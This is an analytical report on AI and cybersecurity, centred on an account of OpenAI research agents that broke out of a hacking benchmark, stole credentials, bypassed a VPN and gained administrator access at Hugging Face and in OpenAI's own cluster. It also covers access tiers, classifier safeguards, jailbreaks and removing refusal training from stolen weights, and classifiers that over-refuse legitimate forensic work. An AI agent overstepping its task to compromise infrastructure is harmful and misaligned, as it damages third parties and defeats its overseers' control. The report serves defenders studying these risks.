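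This protection matters against agents as well as thieves, because OpenAI's agents became administrators of one of the company's research clusters in July. OpenAI has since quarantined the weights of the research model that led the attack and says it is tightening access to weights more generally.

### What production instructions changed in OpenAI's test

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI compared the light, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models with the harness and system prompt of Codex, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate of such attempts could fall by more than 99%. This matches the hundredfold reduction it reports for ChatGPT's harness.

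This is a surprisingly large effect for a measure that enforces nothing. Text can evidently make an agent much less likely to try something, though Pirch and colleagues are right that it can't stop the agent from doing it.

A single company's test can show that an effect exists under the conditions the company chose, but not how far the effect extends, and OpenAI designed this test around behaviour it already knew about. The published result doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the rest of the harness. It also omits both the number of runs and the original rate, and rare behaviour takes many runs to measure. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent runs produce no attempts, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

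In a related test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs. OpenAI would need more than 500 runs with no attempts to show a hundredfold reduction from that rate. Astra made no attempts in the related test, which is encouraging, but that result would show such a reduction only if the test included more than 500 runs.

Even a real hundredfold reduction might not be enough. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and 1% of 700 is seven.

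The result still suggests an easy way to improve cyber evaluations. Testers have to switch off the classifiers to measure a model's full skill, but they could keep clear instructions to stay within bounds. Someone would need to check whether models still solve as many tasks with those instructions.

OpenAI also believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This is probably true but not very informative, because classifiers that block dangerous hacking would also have blocked ExploitGym's tasks.

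### One request from two kinds of user

Suppose a security engineer at the online store suspects a flaw in the payment page and asks a model for a working exploit to convince a sceptical manager that the flaw is real.

An ordinary user might send this request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. Its classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders could use the answer. Anthropic counts writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which it intends to block until it can better restrict access to trusted users. At launch, Fable 5 passed such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the engineer would still get a reply. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

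The engineer would probably do better to ask for a patch, since fixing a known flaw is in the benign category. But the classifiers have a "safety margin", so a request must look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepts that it will block some harmless work.

A request to search the store's code for unknown flaws is harder to classify. Anthropic wants to let the model find flaws that other widely available models could find and block it from finding the rest. The aim is sensible, but a classifier may have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

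The engineer's company has to apply for vetted access to get the exploit. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 6. Defense Access covers responding to incidents, analysing malware and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds exploit writing and authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and the software that moves money between banks.

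| Request about the online store | Ordinary user | Defense Access | Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a known flaw | Allowed, with some false alarms | Allowed | Allowed |
| Check whether a suspected flaw is real | May be blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write a working exploit | Blocked | Outside the tier | Allowed |
| Knock the store offline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

For Red Team Access, the company must prove its identity and show evidence of an established security programme. It must also name its testing team, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and run background checks. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but currently takes longer. An administrator then gives the engineer access. The classifiers should now let the request through, but Anthropic warns that they still sometimes block permitted work. Anthropic normally keeps the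 data and can withdraw access at any time.

These checks verify who the user is much better than they verify what the user is attacking. Anthropic relies largely on the company's word that it owns the target or has permission to test it. A criminal who stole an engineer's login would also gain the engineer's access, so the programme requires multi-factor authentication and, where it allows access keys at all, requires them to expire within a week.

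### The access programmes in force

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) initially limited access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic.

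On June 2, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users. Since October, Glasswing's members have been moving into the Specialized Access tier, which allows up to 25 users per organisation.

Access is now much wider than it was in April. All three tiers include the newest restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher with a passport and a phone camera can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications in two days. Permission to use the model for attacks remains scarce.

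OpenAI chose a similar arrangement for Astra. On September 1, shortly before the release, it announced that the public version would have limited cyber abilities and that a small group of testers would get the rest. Forlini reports that the testers included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, though OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was satisfied with the model's performance.

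Both companies rely on safeguards to restrict use, rather than withholding the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's cyber safeguards would therefore give a member of the public roughly what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Anthropic reported finding no critical-severity jailbreak in the previous version, Fable 5.1, which is reassuring but depends on how hard people looked.

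### Eighteen days of export controls

The US government briefly imposed a much blunter limit. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took effect immediately. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export or re-export its Mythos and Fable models, or to transfer them within a country. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

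Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. As a result, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off American defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. The legal question never had to be settled in this case. Anthropic reports that it first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on June 26. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 30 that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic restored access the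 next day.

The June letter no longer restricts either model. The government still has some influence over who gets the strongest tools, because it works with Anthropic to review every application for Specialized Access.

The episode showed that a government can cut off worldwide access to a closed model almost immediately. Selective access was also possible, but it took two weeks to arrange and depended on approving particular organisations.

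### When the weights are public or stolen

A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5.2 would have Mythos 5.2, because the classifiers, identity checks and account monitoring run on the developer's servers. The thief could also write new system instructions. Only refusal training would come with the weights, and Zhuo and colleagues point out that further training on a small dataset can remove it. The developer couldn't update the safeguards in the stolen copy or switch it off.

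The same is true of any open-weight model, which people can get without stealing it. Its maker can train it to refuse requests, but users can remove the refusals. Schneier slightly overstates the problem in writing that such a model can't have guardrails.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. This protection would remain if the model were stolen, but Zhuo and colleagues doubt that it does much against hacking. A model that is good at reasoning about code can work out new attacks without having read about them, and an agent with tools can look up what it doesn't know.

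### How far behind open-weight models are

Schneier's conclusion that control is futile depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Part of the evidence in his Foreign Policy essay is that the company Aisle reproduced Mythos's flaw-finding results with a smaller model.

Aisle's result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Mythos Preview found flaws that experts and automated tools had missed for years, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Finding a flaw again after it is public is easier, because people know it exists and may know where to look. Schneier doesn't say whether Aisle's system searched whole programs or only the relevant parts. He also doesn't say that it turned the flaws into exploits, which Mythos Preview did far better than Claude Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. The result does support his more modest point that a good harness can make up for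 some of a model's weakness.

Schneier also cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 but gives no measurement of its hacking ability, which can differ a good deal from general performance. The model's use of an open connection in Frontier Security's test is also weak evidence of its skill.

The best available estimate is still AISI's from July, which put a different Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. OODA Loop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* reports that GLM-5.2 may already match them, but cites only unnamed "early research". AISI's range is close to the lead of "a few months" that Schneier assumed, so he seems to be right about the pace, even though his examples are weak. However, the range describes the gap at only one point in time, and K3 was brand new when he wrote.

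If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. Anthropic's forecast in June was slightly later. It expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months and warned that they could release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. By either estimate, restrictions on Mythos Preview-level abilities will soon stop mattering, if they haven't already. Restrictions on newer models can still keep attackers several months behind.

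Anthropic's rules partly allow for this, because they measure danger against what people can already get elsewhere. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, as an example. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. By the same reasoning, a restriction should lapse once open-weight models can do what it forbids, because it then hinders only people who follow the rules.

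### What defenders did with the time

A lead of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months. This is good evidence that limited access has some benefit, although each flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it.

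Fixing 10,000 flaws within AISI's range of four to seven months would require about 1,400 to 2,500 repairs a month. This pace is possible. CyberScoop reports that people patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the weaker Opus 4.8. But those flaws were probably easier on average, and Glasswing's partners kept finding more. In the June announcement, Anthropic called verifying, disclosing and patching flaws the new bottleneck. CyberScoop also cites a joint report in which three security organisations concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

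A finished patch also has to reach the people who use the software. Two of the five sandbox products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined were running engines more than a year old. A lead of four to seven months might not make users of such products any safer. The lead helps most with software that updates itself, such as web browsers, and least with equipment that nobody maintains.

### The cost to legitimate security work

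The delay also helps only defenders who have access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, considers the attack on Hugging Face the strongest case yet that unequal access makes software less secure.

These restrictions can also flag or block legitimate requests. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, a common programming tool, and being told that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, but ITPro reports that commercial models' guardrails blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the July attack.

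Forrester cites Anthropic's figure that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions switch to the weaker model. That average understates how often security staff are interrupted, because their work is much more likely to trigger the classifiers. If security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of those sessions, the overall rate could still be only 2%.

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the safeguards could interrupt long-running tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that runs through a customer's own software stops.

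Vetting reduces these burdens more for large organisations than for small ones. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access. A small store that relies on outside testers has to find an approved firm, and that firm needs a second approval before it can use the model for clients. Defenders outside the United States also learned in June that they could lose access overnight.

Better classifiers can reduce how often legitimate work is blocked. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, even though the company kept a wide safety margin because the newer model was more capable.

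Another approach is to give defenders the results of a restricted model without letting them prompt it directly. Anthropic announced in August 2026, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, that Claude Security could scan customers' code with Mythos 5 and suggest patches. Partner companies would build the model into their own products in a similar way. Users of these products receive patches or alerts and cannot ask the model for an exploit.

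Limiting what comes out of the model, instead of judging everyone's intentions, seems the most promising way to help organisations that would never pass a strict review. A list of flaws is useful to attackers too, so the provider still has to check that customers scan only their own code. The approach also works only for jobs that somebody has turned into a product, so it doesn't suit a company in the middle of an unfamiliar attack, which needs to ask its own questions.

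## Limiting the damage of AI attacks inside a target's network

An organisation under attack controls its own network, though it can't switch off the attacking model. Once the model compromises one machine, the network's layout largely determines how many others it compromises.

### One compromised server in two networks

Suppose the online store has 200 machines and an attacker's agent takes over the web server through a zero-day. In a flat network, every machine can contact every other. Network segmentation divides the network into parts and allows traffic between them only where a job requires it. The segmented store below also applies least privilege and strong authentication. Strong authentication requires something beyond a password to log in, such as a physical key that an agent can't copy from a file.

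| The agent's next step | Flat network | Segmented network |
|---|---|---|
| Look for other machines | All 199 answer | Six answer |
| Try an administrator password found on the web server | It opens every server | It fails without the physical key |
| Read the customer database | The agent copies all of it | The web server's account can fetch one order at a time |
| Attack the backups | The agent deletes them | The web server has no connection to them |

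The remaining measures protect the six machines the agent can still contact. Fast patching removes the known flaws the agent would probably try first. Endpoint detection uses sensors on each machine to alert staff or cut the machine off from the network. Tested recovery means staff have practised rebuilding machines and restoring data, so they know the backups work.

A rough calculation shows why the number of reachable machines matters so much. Suppose each compromised machine can contact *k* others, and the agent takes over each of those with probability *p*. One compromised machine then leads to *R* = *kp* more on average, and each of those leads to *R* more. As long as *R* is below 1, the expected total is

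1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

If *R* is 1 or more, this sum has no limit, and the attack can spread through much of the network. In the flat network, that happens once the agent can take over one machine in 199. With six reachable machines, the agent has to be much better:

| Chance of taking over a reachable machine | *R* | Expected number of compromised machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
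| 10% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.2 | Limited only by the size of the network |

The calculation assumes independent attempts and ignores machines that several others can reach, so the exact numbers mean little. The sudden rise near *R* = 1 is more informative, because it implies that a segmented network could contain one generation of agents and fail against a slightly better one. A password that works on every machine can also make containment fail suddenly, because it raises *p* to nearly 100% wherever the agent can connect.

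### Which limits held at Hugging Face

The July attack tested several of these limits on a real network. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a Hugging Face worker's temporary credentials. These let it read about that machine and the job running there, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets, as it should under least privilege.

Another agent got much further from a similar starting point. The worker it controlled could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, although a machine that processes strangers' files has no obvious need for that secret. The secret gave the agent a way around many of the boundaries between clusters. The agent used it to list about 54 destinations and view one cluster as an administrator, though it could not change anything there at that stage.

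Hugging Face also protected its code repositories with a VPN, a private network that only approved machines can join. Agents got past this protection by stealing VPN credentials and enrolling a machine outside the company. Tailscale, which makes the VPN, acknowledged that an agent had used a stolen key. It suggested safer default settings, logs of network connections and workload identity federation, in which a machine proves what it is through the platform it runs on. That last measure addresses the right weakness, because nobody has to store a long-lived key that an agent could steal and use to cross the network boundary.

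The harm to customers was small. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking tests. The agents also read some operational records of search queries. The network's defences were not the only reason the harm was small. The agents were looking for material about their tasks, and criminals with the same access would probably have taken much more.

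### Detection and rebuilding

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts. It discovered the attack when this system connected several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, explains that the agents' early probes had each fallen below the threshold for alerting staff.

Weak signals can add up to strong evidence of an intrusion. If a certain kind of probe is three times as likely to come from an intruder as from ordinary traffic, one probe is weak evidence, but six independent probes multiply the odds of an intrusion by 3⁶, or 729. Lee also recommends decoys, because agents have trouble telling fake credentials from real ones.

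Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", which probably means Monday at the earliest. The agents had first run commands on its servers on Saturday afternoon and had administrator-level access by Sunday morning. Detection came too late to keep them out of the clusters, although a few days is fast by ordinary standards. SecurityWeek reports that in 2025 the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, and that 34% of victims learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organization. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

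Hugging Face then closed the two routes by which datasets could run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what its clusters can run. It checked its published software packages and found them clean. An altered package could have spread the attack to everyone who installed it.

Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, stored copies of a machine's software in a known good state. The agents had left test code all over the systems, and responders couldn't distinguish it from real rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in a machine. Rebuilding a machine was safer than trying to prove it clean. An organisation can rebuild quickly only if it already has the images and knows how to use them.

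The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists mass replacement of credentials and rebuilding from fixed images among the steps that "worked". These steps clearly helped Hugging Face recover, but it is less certain that they stopped the attack, because it faded as large numbers of OpenAI's runs ended. Agents still trying to get back in would have been a harder test.

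### Forensic requests that hosted models refused

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what had happened. It first sent them to leading models through commercial services. The records were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

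Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Analysis agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also let Hugging Face avoid sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. The final reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the code that the attacking agents had encrypted.

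That success was partly luck, because Hugging Face recovered many of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Few victims will get their attacker's records. SANS also warns that the evidence was mixed with agents' monologues and invented details, so a fluent AI summary of it could easily be wrong.

Hugging Face doesn't consider its experience an argument against guardrails on hosted models. It advises organisations to choose and test a capable model before an attack, one they can run on their own hardware. This seems more reliable than depending on vetted access, which helps only organisations that applied before the attack. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used, could read the logs despite being months behind the leading closed models at hacking, which shows that a defender doesn't always need the strongest model.

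### Patching against the clock

Hugging Face had to deal with new flaws in its own software. Most organisations also have to keep up with published flaws in software they bought, and the main annual surveys show them falling behind. These surveys came out in 2026 but describe 2025:

| What the survey measured | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time from a patch's release to first exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days |
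| Median time from a flaw's publication to the US list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Median time organisations took to fix a flaw | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of flaws on the US list that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |

The first row comes from the security firm Mandiant, as reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attackers, on average, used a flaw before its maker released a patch. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives the figures for how soon flaws reached the US list kept by CISA, the government's cyber security agency. The repair figures come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as reported by Information Security Buzz.

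Patching is more useful than the average of −7 days suggests. That average covers only exploited flaws, and a few zero-days exploited for months can pull it down. Attacks also continue after a patch appears. Help Net Security describes a flaw that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards. Installing the patch quickly could have stopped the later groups. Rapid7 found that attackers exploited only 0.8% of newly disclosed flaws in 2025, so an organisation that can't fix everything can still do a lot by first fixing the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit.

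Even so, 43 days is very slow. Suppose the share of machines still unpatched after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the median repair time. A 43-day median would leave 92% of machines vulnerable after five days, the median time it took a flaw to reach the US list. A seven-day median would leave 61% vulnerable, and a one-day median only 3%. Patching in a week instead of six weeks gives little protection against the fastest attackers, although it greatly shortens the time in which slower ones can succeed.

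AI doesn't seem to have caused this gap. The number of listed flaws that organisations had to deal with rose by half in a year, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the patching backlog more than AI, though they expect newer models to make it worse. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says the data cover November 2024 to October 2025, so they predate Claude Mythos Preview. In that period, exploited flaws accounted for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials as the most common way into a network for the first time in the study's 19 years.

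Segmentation and detection can still help where no patch exists, but they work better on some devices than on others. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* notes that espionage groups target VPN devices and routers, which usually lack endpoint detection. These devices often enforce the boundaries between parts of a network.

### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

AI can help defenders catch up, but published figures give a clearer picture of how many flaws it finds than of how many are fixed. Project Glasswing found 10,000 serious flaws. People patched 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Security, but that is a different programme with a weaker model, so dividing one number by the other would not give a repair rate. Measuring that rate would require tracking one set of findings from confirmation to a patch, and then to the patch's installation on the machines that need it.

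The last of these steps, applying the patches, may leave the most flaws unfixed. If maintainers wrote a patch for every Glasswing flaw, and organisations fixed those flaws as thoroughly as they fixed the ones on the US list in 2025, only about a quarter would be fully fixed. Software that updates itself should do better, but finding more flaws doesn't help people who were already 43 days behind to catch up.

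*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, is similarly cautious about defensive AI as a whole. Early deployments show that AI can speed up monitoring and some repairs, but the strongest results still come from pilots and controlled settings. Some experts cited in the report warn that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases. AI-written repairs therefore need testing before they go into a live system, which takes up some of the time AI saved.

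### Advice from governments, companies and CSIS

On June 22, 2026, a month before it became widely known that the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) called on organisations to act and said they expected AI to transform hacking within months. The five countries are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Dawn's *Five Eyes spy alliance warns AI can outpace cybersecurity norms* quotes the agencies' warning that "Breaches will occur", which they followed with advice to prepare to contain them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* adds that they recommended getting the basics right, using several layers of defence, and using AI to find flaws and monitor unusual behaviour.

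The open letter of August 27, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, was more urgent. It has more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The signatories ask every organisation to treat cyber defence like an ongoing incident that takes priority over everything except critical business. They want governments to pay for defences at essential services that can't afford them, and AI companies to provide access to models, money and practical help.

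TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that the letter sets no deadlines. The letter does propose that security companies measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Those would be good measures, and the signatories could start by publishing them for their own products. There is good reason to ask for these figures because many signatories sell the AI and security tools that the letter recommends.

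CSIS addresses its proposals to the US government. It wants Congress to require or reward searches for flaws and to fund repairs for small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects. It also proposes minimum security standards for software that the government buys, taking effect six months after officials agree on them. A new research centre would collect reports of breaches and publish trends every quarter. Quarterly reporting is one of the more valuable ideas, because annual surveys are too slow to show the effects of models released since the spring.

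Much of this advice is decades old, and the evidence for its value against AI agents is still thin:

| Advice | Who gives it | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare to contain breaches | Five Eyes agencies | At Hugging Face, agents gained administrator-level access in under 13 hours; the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure |
| Fix the most dangerous flaws quickly | Open letter, CSIS | Median repair time had risen to 43 days before either appeared |
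| Use AI to detect attacks | Five Eyes agencies, open letter, CSIS | It worked at Hugging Face, though after the agents had spread |
| Give more defenders capable AI | Open letter, CSIS | Hugging Face estimates that it saved days of analysis |

Hugging Face is a single case with no comparison group. A better test would run the same agents on copies of one network with different defences and record how far they get in each. AISI's Zero Energy comes close to this, but nobody was defending it.

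### Who is left exposed

Old equipment is the hardest to protect. A water company may depend on a control system that no longer gets patches from its maker or that can't be restarted without interrupting the supply. The open letter recommends compensating controls, meaning protections that make up for the missing patch. Segmentation is the obvious one, because a pump controller is much harder to attack if it accepts commands from only one machine. That machine then needs the patches and monitoring that the controller can't have.

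CSIS expects small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects to lag because they often lack money, urgency and expertise. It thinks the risk to small firms may be falling as they move to cloud services with professional security teams. That is plausible for the machines the provider runs, but the move helps less with what customers set up themselves, such as the application on Modal that agents took over in July while Modal's own isolation held.

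Small organisations would also have trouble copying Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face's business includes hosting AI models, so it had the hardware to run GLM-5.2 and staff who knew how. A hospital without either could use a security firm that keeps a tested model ready for many clients. The hospital would still need someone available on a Saturday afternoon with the authority to disconnect its systems.
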